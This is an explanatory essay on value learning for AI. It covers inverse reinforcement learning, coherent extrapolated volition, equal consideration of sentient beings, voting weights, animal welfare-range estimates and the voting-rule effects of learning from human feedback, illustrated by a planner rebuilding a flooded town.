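# Inferring Preferences from Data, and the Human Values That Resist Inference

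## The question and the concepts it needs

Value learning is the problem of building an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns what people want and acts on it. Such a system can draw on people's choices, their words and their ratings of its earlier answers. One hope is that a capable enough model could manage with much less data by working out most of what people want from a few general principles, such as giving every being's interests equal consideration. Whether it could depends on how many preferences follow from general principles. Of those that do not, some can be inferred from evidence about the beings who have them, and others may stay unknown until somebody states them.

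Suppose a reservoir is about to cover a small town, and an AI system has to plan a new one for the four thousand residents, their cattle and dogs, and their dead. The planner can guess much of what it needs to know. Nobody wants to be in pain, so houses need heating, barns need shade and water, and the clinic should not sit at the end of an unlit road. The graveyard is harder to plan. In the old town every grave faces east, toward a hill, but a planner that knew only about soil, drainage and the human nervous system would have no reason to face the graves that way, and might well line them up along the slope. Looking at the old graveyard would nearly solve this, but the new site is on the far side of the hill, where a grave can face east or face the hill but not both. The old graves fit either custom, so the planner can't tell from them which one the residents follow.

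As Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, people find it obvious that others dislike pain, insult, exclusion, cold and hunger, but a machine needs specific criteria to tell what people would consider good or bad.

### Preferences, values and rewards

A preference is a being's ranking of one outcome above another, whether or not the being ever acts on the ranking or states it. Behaviour does not always match preference. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing they will get the other one. Three-year-olds frequently point at the tray with five treats and so end up with two. Anyone who inferred their preferences directly from their pointing would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

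A value is how much an outcome matters to a being, for its own sake or for what it leads to. A reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is for the agent, and researchers usually use it to represent basic preferences formally. For example, a flu vaccination isn't rewarding in itself, but a person who dreads the flu may value it highly for what it prevents. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) warns that a system that can't represent this difference may see someone get vaccinated and conclude that the person finds vaccination rewarding in itself. Researchers use these terms loosely, though. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and de Font-Reaulx invites readers to substitute "desire" or "preference" wherever he writes "value".

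A bare ranking also leaves out the reasons behind it. Sotala illustrates this with American law, which traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes raised the question of whether landowners could forbid flights overhead. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that, intuitively, this change did little to weaken landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. A system that knew only that people preferred ownership all the way up could not have reached that judgment, because it would not know what the ownership was for. The town planner has the same problem with its rows of east-facing graves.

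A sentient being is one that can have good or bad experiences. The residents, their cattle and their dogs are sentient, but the hill is not. Moret also counts wild animals and digital minds that people may one day create, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. Testimony is what people say about their own preferences and values, so cattle cannot give it. It includes an elder's account of the burial custom, the reasons someone gives at a planning meeting, a written charter, and a score out of five on a feedback form.

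### From fixed goals to value learning

A designer can direct a machine by writing down its goal, but the written goal leaves things out. A planner whose only goal was short journeys would run a road through a graveyard if that saved a minute. Adding more goals helps less than one might expect. Heylighen gives the example of buying an ordinary product, where the buyer may care about sustainability, safety, beauty, price, reliability, bulk and much else. Even if the designer stops at 24 criteria, someone still has to decide how elegant the product is, whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or only one and a half times, and whether the criteria add up in any simple way. Heylighen also holds that most values are implicit, so people rely on them in making decisions without being aware of it and cannot write them down accurately.

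In value learning, the system has to learn its goal rather than being given it by the designer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) formalizes this as a cooperative game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the score of both, but the robot does not know that function at the start, so learning about the human helps it score.

The approach goes back to inverse reinforcement learning, a problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed in 1998. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward, whereas the inverse problem is to infer the reward function from behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018) describe it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that the designer doesn't have to specify the reward function by hand. Ng and Russell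 (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for the problem. They also identified the difficulty that the graveyard illustrates, which is that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

Later work relied more on asking people than on watching them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgments of a system's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then train the system to score well according to that model. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) still groups this method with inverse reinforcement learning, because both treat human preferences as a single objective whose authority does not change over time. Some researchers now model values separately. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each value its own component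 in a list of rewards and tests this on route choice in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. Even there, the values correlate, which complicates the learning.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious early proposal was *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B. A helper who gives Fred box A does what he asked but does not help him. In a fuller sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this sense of wanting "volition". Extrapolating a volition means working out what a person would ask for under better conditions.

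His proposal applies this to everyone at once. A very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, came closer to being the people they wish to be, and had developed further in each other's company. It should act only where the resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky gives three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is today.
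- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as with someone who will not want a banana if he gets one and will complain if he does not.

Agreement in this scheme depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one among 60%. Stopping something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Where people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

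*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the proposal as an early version of indirect normativity, the strategy of giving a system a procedure for finding its goals instead of the goals themselves. The procedure takes only a paragraph to state, but it depends on detailed information about people as well as a general principle. Yudkowsky supposes that the AI would have a complete readout of each person's brain state, or at least an approximate model of each mind.

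Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later outline on a site of explanatory articles, restricts the extrapolation to humans alive now and advises against attempting it with the first advanced AI. It argues that if humans ought to care about animals, extrapolated humans will conclude this and act on it. Moret finds this too uncertain and calls for including all sentient beings in the extrapolation directly.

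### Deriving a preference and inferring one

Deriving a preference from principle means using general principles and facts about a being's situation to work out what it wants, without data from that being or others of its kind. Inferring a preference from data means estimating it from evidence about the being, such as its choices, words or body.

Derivation can be useful. In *AvE*, Du and colleagues (2020) designed assistants that help a person without any information about the person's goal. The assistants work on the principle that people reach whatever they want more easily when their actions have more effect on their surroundings, which the field calls empowerment. A town planner working on this principle would build ramps, wide doors and more than one road out of town, without needing to ask anyone. It would also leave the grave plots unmarked, because families who may choose which way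 the graves face have more control than families who may not. But it could not tell which direction the families would choose.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) makes the idea precise. It measures empowerment by the mutual information I(a; s⁺) between a person's present action a and a later situation s⁺, which is how much better one can predict the later situation after learning which action the person took. If every action leads to the same place, the figure is zero. The paper includes a proof that, when the assistant looks far enough ahead, raising empowerment puts a floor under the reward that people obtain on average. Among its assumptions is that every pattern of rewards over the possible situations is equally likely, which amounts to knowing nothing about what people want. The floor holds for the average over all those patterns, so a particular family with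 a particular hill could still lose out. (The method is also not a pure case of derivation, since it estimates empowerment from the person's behaviour, though it never infers a reward function.)

Suppose that residents on their way to market walk around the old graveyard, although the path across it would save them five minutes. From a record of these walks, the planner infers that keeping off the graves is worth more than five minutes to them. This inference assumes that the residents know about the path and mostly act on what they want. Either assumption could be false. Even if both are true, the conclusion may be wrong, because the residents may avoid the path for another reason, such as flooding or a bad-tempered dog kept there.

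A preference can sometimes be inferred from data even when it can't be derived from general principles, and this is partly true of the burial custom. No general principle implies that the direction should be east, but anyone with a compass could discover this in the old graveyard, where they would also find the ambiguity about the hill.

The two are harder to distinguish in a language model, which learns to predict human text. Heylighen argues that such models absorb human values from that text along with knowledge. So a model may predict that nobody wants to be in pain without having derived it, because its training text includes what a great many people have written about pain.

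### Three positions

On one view, a few general principles are enough, and a capable model fills in the rest. The undated essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes evolutionary psychology as the general theory that would explain what humans value, why they value it, and when they are likely to get it wrong. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) starts from accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals needs them to succeed. It claims generality only for these principles and otherwise defers to a plurality of views. De Font-Reaulx argues that people value many things for the sake of other things they value, so a model can use some of a person's values to predict more of them, even for events that have never happened.

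The opposing view is that human values are many and particular, and that someone has to supply them. De Font-Reaulx describes this view before arguing against it: people value fast cars, freedom of speech, Liverpool scoring, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which have no obvious common denominator. Arbital quotes the start of the philosopher William Frankena's list of ends in themselves, which begins with life, consciousness and activity, and notes that 25 more items follow the quoted ones. It adds that even the full list is incomplete, and that only an analysis of human minds could complete it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further, arguing that the idea of a hidden goal for humanity has little use and that people instead have their own culture's "thick and particularistic morality".

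A third view is that testimony is indispensable but is itself evidence that somebody has to interpret. Fred's request for box A, for example, tells a helper a good deal about what Fred wants, provided the helper also knows what he believes. Yudkowsky thinks that between humans, such interpretation should stop if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. In the town, the planner would have to ask about the graves, and an elder might truthfully answer that the dead have always faced the hill. She may never have had to decide whether she means the hill itself or the sunrise behind it, since in the old town no grave could face one without the other.

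## What equal consideration and voting weights settle, and what they leave open

A planner who knew exactly what every resident, cow and dog wanted would still have to decide what to do when those wants conflict. Structural principles, which are rules for counting or combining preferences, help with this without adding anything about what anyone wants. The best known is equal consideration.

### Equal consideration, equal treatment and equal votes

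The philosopher Peter Singer made the principle of equal consideration famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). It holds that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. If a burn would hurt a dog as much as it would hurt a child, the dog's pain matters as much as the child's, regardless of species.

Equal consideration often leads to unequal treatment. Singer imagines a rescuer with two doses of morphine after an earthquake. One victim is in agony with a crushed leg, and the other is in mild pain with a gashed thigh. Equal treatment would mean a dose each. But one dose would do little for the victim with the crushed leg, and a second would still relieve more pain in her than in the other victim, so equal consideration favours giving her both. The same act can also affect species differently. A slap that makes a baby cry may hardly bother a horse, and the principle doesn't require treating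 the two slaps as equally bad.

Equal votes can conflict with equal consideration. A ballot counts a resident who would lose her farm the same as one who would gain a slightly shorter walk. The first resident has more at stake, so someone applying Singer's principle of equal consideration would care more about the farm. A voting weight is the number by which a rule multiplies one being's preferences before combining them with everyone else's. Equal consideration rules out some reasons for giving a cow a low weight, such as her species, but her preferences may still count for less where she has less at stake.

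Equal consideration means the town's planner can't leave the cattle and dogs out of its calculations. But the principle doesn't settle whether cattle mind crowding more than cold, or how a crowded barn compares with a resident's longer walk to work.

### Whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them

Baum (2017), in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence*, sorts the remaining decisions into three: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out those views), and aggregation (how to combine them). He was responding to proposals, including coherent extrapolated volition, that take an AI's ethics from society so that its designers don't have to impose their own. He argues that designers can't hand these decisions to the AI, because it would need some answer to all three before it could consult anyone. Democracies have had the same problem. In the United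 States and other countries, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Decisions about standing can greatly change the outcome. About a quarter of the people alive when Baum was writing were under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive now. Baum also considers robots that manage livestock. Robots that learned their values only from people could continue the abuse of animals on factory farms, or even worsen it if they replaced farmhands who had more sympathy for the animals than the managers did. Robots that also learned from the livestock might treat the animals better or, in an extreme case, conclude that they should set them free.

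Two ways of measuring the same person's values can give opposite results. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car would speed if it learned from her driving, but save energy if it learned from a questionnaire. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people discount the future, in which the rates ran from minus 6% (valuing future gains above present ones) to infinity (giving the future no value). He thinks much of the spread came from differences in method. Cows and frogs can't answer questionnaires, and designers who watch their behaviour or scan their brains have to make sweeping assumptions to interpret what they find.

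Extrapolating people's values, as Yudkowsky proposes, requires further choices, such as whether people reflect alone or together and for how long. Baum is also not convinced that reflection reliably improves values. He points to the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that it is wrong to have children, a view that would lead to human extinction if everyone acted on it.

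Aggregation can fail even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose three residents are voting on three possible sites for the new town. One ranks the sites A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Asking how strongly each resident feels could resolve it, but the planner would then have to compare strength of feeling between people. Some people also hold protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything. If one resident insists that nobody may ever move a grave and another insists that nobody may ever build on the pasture, each preference is in effect infinitely strong. Capping the strength of both preferences would let the planner add them up, but this would misrepresent both residents.

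A system can also acquire a voting rule by accident. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it, so those who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it to be obscene.

Equal consideration partly settles the question of who has standing, because it includes every being with interests, though somebody still has to find out which beings those are. It doesn't help with measurement. It suggests aggregating interests by adding them up according to their size.

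### The weighted sum

The usual formula for adding up preferences is

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is a number for how good an outcome is for being i (its utility), wᵢ is that being's voting weight, and W is the outcome's overall score. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that an overall ranking must take this form if it meets three conditions:

- Each being has consistent preferences between gambles, in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined. This makes it possible to assign utilities to outcomes so that the being always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.
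- The overall ranking is consistent in the same sense.
- If every being is indifferent between two gambles, they are equally good in the overall ranking.

In outline, the proof is short. Two gambles that give every being the same utility must get the same score, so W can depend only on the list of utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each being's utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for the outcomes, and the W score for the toss must also be halfway between the scores for the outcomes. The same reasoning works for a coin with any bias. Only a weighted sum, perhaps with a constant added, behaves like this. If an outcome must also rank higher whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights can be positive.

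The theorem leaves the weights open. A ranking that gives one resident a weight of 1 and all other beings a weight of one millionth each meets all these conditions, and so does a ranking with equal weights. Equal consideration can't settle the matter just by setting every weight to 1, because the units of utility are arbitrary too. Multiplying all of a hen's utilities by three doesn't change the choices they predict, including her choices between gambles, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day was hottest. So no record of her choices can show which set of numbers is right. Yet tripling her utilities changes W exactly as tripling her weight would. A weight of 1 each therefore has no definite meaning until someone has fixed the units, which requires a comparison between a hen's utility and a human's that Harsanyi's conditions don't supply.

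### One resident and two hens

Suppose the planner has one sunny patch of ground left, which could become a vegetable garden for a resident (option A) or a run for two hens (option B). The resident values A at 10 and B at 0, while each hen values A at 0 and B at 4.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Winner | What the planner has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the raw numbers | 10 | 8 | A | How strong each preference is, in a unit that means the same for hens and humans |
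| One vote each | 1 | 2 | B | Which option each being prefers |
| Scale each being from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | B | Each being's best and worst option, and how any others are spaced between them |
| Scale from 0 to 1, with a hen weight of 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | A | The same, plus a reason for choosing 0.3 |

The garden's win on the raw numbers depends on the unit used for the hens' values. Writing each hen's value as 12 instead of 4 would change nothing about the hens' behaviour, but the run would then win by 24 to 10. Scaling everyone from 0 to 1 removes the arbitrary unit by assuming that every being has equally much at stake, so a hen who barely cares about the run counts as much as one who is desperate for it. On that scale, the patch goes to the resident if each hen's weight is below 0.5 and to the hens if it is above 0.5.

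Singer's principle of equal consideration compares interests by their size, so it favours adding up the raw numbers for the strength of people's preferences, provided those numbers are comparable between people. But this rule requires the most knowledge. Giving each person one vote requires much less, though only because it leaves out how strongly people care.

### Estimating how much a hen can feel

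One way to find a common unit is to estimate each species' welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states a being can experience, usually stated relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, based on research from 2021 and 2022, gives figures for 11 farmed species.

Because nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pleasure directly, the researchers began with theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal learn or letting it compare options on a single scale. They listed more than 100 traits that might vary with those functions and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species. They then combined the results from several models, using random simulations to get a spread of values. They adjusted these for the chance that some species have a faster rate of experience than humans, and for the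 probability that each species is sentient at all. The table shows the welfare ranges of six of the species, with a human's set at 1.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

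The pig's upper figure is about 200 times its lower one, and the shrimp's estimates run from zero to more than a human's. Some of this spread comes from differences between the models. For example, one model estimates welfare ranges from neuron counts, and leaving it out would raise the pig's 5th percentile from 0.005 to 0.20.

The spread in the estimates can change whether the run or the garden is the better choice. Suppose a run would improve each hen's life by a quarter of her welfare range, and the garden would improve the resident's by a tenth of hers. At the median estimate, the two hens together gain 2 × 0.25 × 0.332, or about 0.17 on the human scale, against the resident's 0.1, so the run is better. The garden is better if a chicken's figure is below 0.2, and the estimates range from 0.002 to 0.869. The planner also needs to know the quarter and the tenth, which depend on what these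 particular hens and this resident want and feel.

The estimates assume that welfare consists entirely of good and bad experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally. Rethink Priorities argues that rejecting the first assumption might cut the animals' figures by about two thirds, but not by much more, since experiences matter a lot on most other theories. The method also scores each trait as present or absent, although a trait such as parental care differs between humans and chickens. Critics add that the choice of traits and models is subjective, and that a much longer list of narrow abilities would probably favour the more intelligent species.

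There is also no independent way to check the results. The researchers find it implausible that bees have larger welfare ranges than salmon, but they keep the result because any adjustment they know of would be arbitrary.

A deeper objection is that intelligence and emotional complexity may not affect how well or badly a life can go. In *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, the philosopher Tatjana Višak examines several arguments that they do and finds none convincing. She concedes that her criticisms are not decisive, but considers it at least as plausible that the capacity for welfare is equal across species as that it differs. If she is right, the comparison easily favors giving the hens their run.

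Rethink Priorities describes its figures as the best available placeholders for decisions that can't wait for better research. Its broader claims are easier to rely on than its median estimates. It is about 65% confident that humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of each other, if those animals are sentient and only experiences matter. That would be enough reason for the planner to consider the hens, but not enough to decide who gets the patch.

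### Giving every sentient being a say

Moret's proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, extends Yudkowsky's scheme from humans to all present and future sentient beings. To show why extrapolating only the volition of humans is unfair, he imagines extrapolating only that of men, or of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. The chief executive might, on reflection, care about everyone else as much as himself, but few people would want to rely on that. Moret thinks animals would face a bigger risk if only humans were included, because humans care most about those who are close and similar to them, and have already built factory farms.

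Moret admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would be, and that they might be strange. He would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, but not all at full weight. In discussion with readers, he has endorsed a rule based on the philosopher Jeff Sebo's work, which multiplies the probability that a being is sentient by the strength its interests would have if it were. If a dust mite had a 1% chance of being sentient, an interest that would have a strength of 5 if it were sentient would count for 0.05.

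The most serious objection is the number of small animals. Roughly 20 quadrillion ants live on Earth, or about 2.5 million for every human. If each ant counted as much as a person, human interests would hardly affect the total. One person also uses enough food and space to support a great many ants, so a system that maximized the total would have reason to replace people with ants. In *After Alignment*, a dialogue with Herd, Roger Dearnaley calls small animals utility monsters, the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for beings that gain so much from resources that maximizing total well-being means giving them everything.

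Lower weights don't easily solve this. If each ant had as much at stake as each person, ants would outweigh humans unless one ant counted for less than 1/2,500,000 of a person. Rethink Priorities didn't study ants, but the lowest median on its list, 0.002 for silkworms, is 5,000 times that threshold, even after a discount for the chance that silkworms aren't sentient. A weight based on the logarithm of the number of connections in the brain would give a human about 14 and an ant about 8, so ants would still outweigh humans by more than a million to one. Weights proportional to how much food and space each species needs would remove the ants' advantage, but the only reason to choose them would be that they give the desired answer, and Dearnaley accepts that such adjustments offend people's sense of fairness.

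He concludes that, for now, only humans should have votes, and that other animals should depend on human goodwill. He thinks an ethical system is like software for a society and should therefore suit the people who live there. Seth Herd, the other participant in the dialogue, sees no better way to keep humans in existence, and hopes they will vote to give other beings good lives. But animals on factory farms already depend on human goodwill, and Moret wants to include them directly for that reason.

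He has replied to the objection about ants that the AI would follow what ants would want after extrapolation, which might not be to have as many ants as possible. The AI would also look for outcomes that respect as many beings' wishes as it can, so it would let humans die out only if no other outcome did better. This is possible, but it relies on guesses about ants' extrapolated wishes, and he has said that such objections made him less confident in the proposal.

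Critics also accuse Moret of assuming what he has to prove. He argues that extrapolating only human values could lead to astronomical amounts of suffering among animals and digital minds, but that is an objection only if their suffering matters morally. He replies that he takes the moral importance of animals as a premise, which other philosophers have defended, and is arguing with people who accept it but think that extrapolating human values is enough. This seems a fair answer to the charge of circularity, though it won't persuade anyone who rejects the premise. A model that began with equal consideration would be in much the same position. It could work out what follows from the principle, but it couldn't learn from data about hens and ants that the principle is right.

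Yudkowsky instead objects that programmers who include animals are siding with the people who care about animals against those who don't. Moret replies that Yudkowsky would include children and people who have never heard of AI, because leaving out the powerless would be unfair, and that animals are powerless too. Even so, Moret doesn't conclude that anyone should implement his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds but misjudged their suffering might create enormous numbers of miserable ones. Pushing to include animals might also provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

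### Copied minds

Digital minds make the problem of numbers worse, since anyone with enough computers could copy them. Baum points out that if every copy of a sentient AI had an equal say, the copies could outvote everyone else. But he also thinks it would arguably be unjust to deny them a say just because they would win, and compares this to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, population size is just one of several ways in which digital minds could benefit far more than humans from the same resources, and most reasonable moral views, including non-utilitarian ones, face some version of the problem.

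Moret tries to stop the AI from exploiting this. If its goal were to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create huge numbers of minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those wishes. He would have it serve the beings who exist at the time of each decision, including new ones once they exist. They would know how the rule worked, so they presumably wouldn't agree to create a population that would take control from them. However, the rule doesn't obviously stop a group of people from making a billion copies of their own supporters without the AI's help.

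Dearnaley has a simpler rule for uploads, which are digital copies of human minds. Each original human body gets one vote, and a person's copies have to share it. Herd objects that two copies who have lived apart for a thousand years are no longer the same person, so there is no good reason for them to share a vote. He also worries that whichever group reproduces fastest will eventually control the future, even without copying. Dearnaley answers that this would happen only if the children agreed with their parents, a point Herd accepts for ordinary children. But Dearnaley concedes that his rule is only a partial solution. If a group could cheaply produce and upload new people, by mass cloning or by having a great many babies, each new body would bring a new vote.

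If an upload and its copy share a single vote and both are in pain, equal consideration still requires counting both pains in full, because sharing a vote doesn't reduce their capacity to suffer. Splitting votes this way might keep an election fair, but copies could still dominate the total if the AI added up interests instead of votes.

### The voting rule in human feedback

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences, often without deliberately choosing a voting rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they usually collect people's choices between two answers. The standard method of predicting these choices gives each answer x a score r(x) and assumes that x is chosen over another answer y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). It fits a single set of scores to everyone's choices, as though one person had made them all.

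Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when people disagree for reasons that aren't in the model's data, this method in effect ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. When people compare answers in pairs, the Borda winner is the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons.

The Borda winner can depend on an answer that has no chance of winning. Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. If every pair is compared equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. B is therefore the Borda winner, although three of the five people prefer A to B. If the developers had not included C, A would have won.

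Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far pooled comparisons can lead a system away from what people want on average. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Users choose almost at random when β is close to zero, and rarely pick the answer they like less when β is high. A method's distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

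Suppose a third of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.4. A has the higher average value, 0.33 to 0.27. If β, which measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more, is 5, the first group chooses A about 99% of the time. The others choose B about 88% of the time, although they care less than half as much. B therefore wins 59% of all comparisons, and training favours the answer with the lower average. If β is 1, the others choose B only 60% of the time, and A wins narrowly with 51%. People choose less consistently when they care less, which gives weaker preferences less weight in the total. As β rises, this effect shrinks and the result approaches one vote per person.

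Some loss is unavoidable, because groups of users with different average preferences can produce exactly the same comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. In the worst case, then, even the best method would achieve only about 40% of the possible average.

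The standard method does worse, with a worst-case distortion of at least about β when β is large and there is no limit on how far training can move the model. When developers keep the model close to its starting point, as they usually do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can even be unbounded for a given β, depending on how developers choose which pairs to compare. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. Its distortion is about β/2 in all these settings, which is the best possible guarantee. The standard method's problem also affects public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which pool users' votes in essentially the same way to rank language models.

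These are worst cases that Gölz and colleagues derived mathematically, so typical losses could be much smaller. Their model also puts everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1. That scale is needed to define the average utility against which the loss is measured, but comparisons alone can't establish it.

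## Inferring preferences from choices

A voting rule takes preferences as input, but people never state most of theirs. Records of their behaviour are often easier to obtain. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such records, and economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both.

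Inferring people's preferences is harder than copying their behaviour, but a copy is of little use once conditions change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past sales can't show directly what Danes would buy if it fell. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated buyers' preferences under the high tax and then simulated other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol made most Danes better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

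### How the inference works

Suppose the town's planner has a year of records showing how residents walk to market. To infer a resident's rewards, it would:

1. list the situations she can be in, the actions open to her in each, and where each action is likely to lead;
2. assume a rule for how she chooses, given what she values;
3. try out a reward function and calculate how probable it makes her recorded choices;
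4. adjust the function until those choices are as probable as possible.

Usually many reward functions fit the data equally well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. A reward function is identifiable only if the data and the stated assumptions rule out all the others.

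The usual assumption about how people choose is the noisy-choice rule:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here, s is the resident's situation, a is an action open to her, and P(a | s) is the probability that she takes it. Q(s, a) is how much the action is worth to her, including what it leads to. The function exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets. The sum covers every action a′ she could take, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. As in Gölz and colleagues' model of pairwise comparisons, β measures how consistently she picks the action she values more.

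The reward function R enters through Q:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation she ends up in, and V(s′) is how much being in that situation is worth. E is an average over the situations the action might lead to. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

If a resident takes the long way round the graveyard on 88% of her walks and the short cut on 12%, the rule implies that β times the difference in Q is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. So the long way is worth 2 more to her if β is 1, but only 1 more if β is 2. The planner can't separate β from the scale of her rewards using these records. This doesn't matter if the planner only wants to predict her walks, but the same missing unit made it hard to compare a resident with a hen.

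Researchers also disagree about where the noise comes from. Economists suppose that each action carries an extra reward that the resident can see and the observer can't, such as a friend waiting on one of the paths. The formula follows if these extra rewards are drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Machine-learning researchers instead suppose that she gets a bonus for varying her behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching settings the two accounts predict the same behaviour, so no record of her walks could show whether she has private reasons or just likes variety.

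### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if the noisy-choice rule is exactly right, the planner can't recover a unique reward function. Suppose the resident's only reward is 10 for arriving at the market. On the way she passes the graveyard gate, where she can go on or turn back. Now assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each situation, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Let Φ be 4 at the gate and 0 everywhere else, and let γ be 0.9.

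| Move | Original reward | Reward with the potential term |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Set out for the gate | 0 | 3.6 |
| Go on from the gate to the market | 10 | 6 |
| Turn back at the gate | 0 | −4 |

From home, the whole trip is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the original rewards and 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9 with the new ones. At the gate, going on and turning back are each worth 4 less than before, so the gap between them is the same. Every choice probability is therefore unchanged, even though the resident walks only to reach the market under the original rewards, but enjoys setting out and hates turning back under the new ones.

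The difference matters once the planner redraws the paths. Suppose the path from her door in the new town loops back to the houses. Walking it is worth nothing to her under the original rewards but 3.6 each time under the new ones, so a planner that had settled on the new rewards would build her a path that only leads back to the houses.

In 2002, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out the extent of this ambiguity. Their result, which Kang gives in the notation of reinforcement learning, assumes that people follow the noisy-choice rule with a known β, and that the observer knows their exact choice probabilities, the discount factor and where every action leads. Then two bounded reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a potential term, averaged over where each action might lead. More data can't reduce this ambiguity, because the result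 already assumes perfect knowledge of the behaviour.

The remedy is to use an anchor, which is one action in each situation whose reward the observer already knows and can set to zero. The observer can then use the logarithms of the choice probabilities to calculate the gap in Q between each action and the anchor. Since the anchor brings no immediate reward, its Q comes entirely from what follows, which gives enough equations to find V in every situation. Subtracting the discounted V from each Q leaves the reward. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacement, because the cost of a new engine was part of the model.

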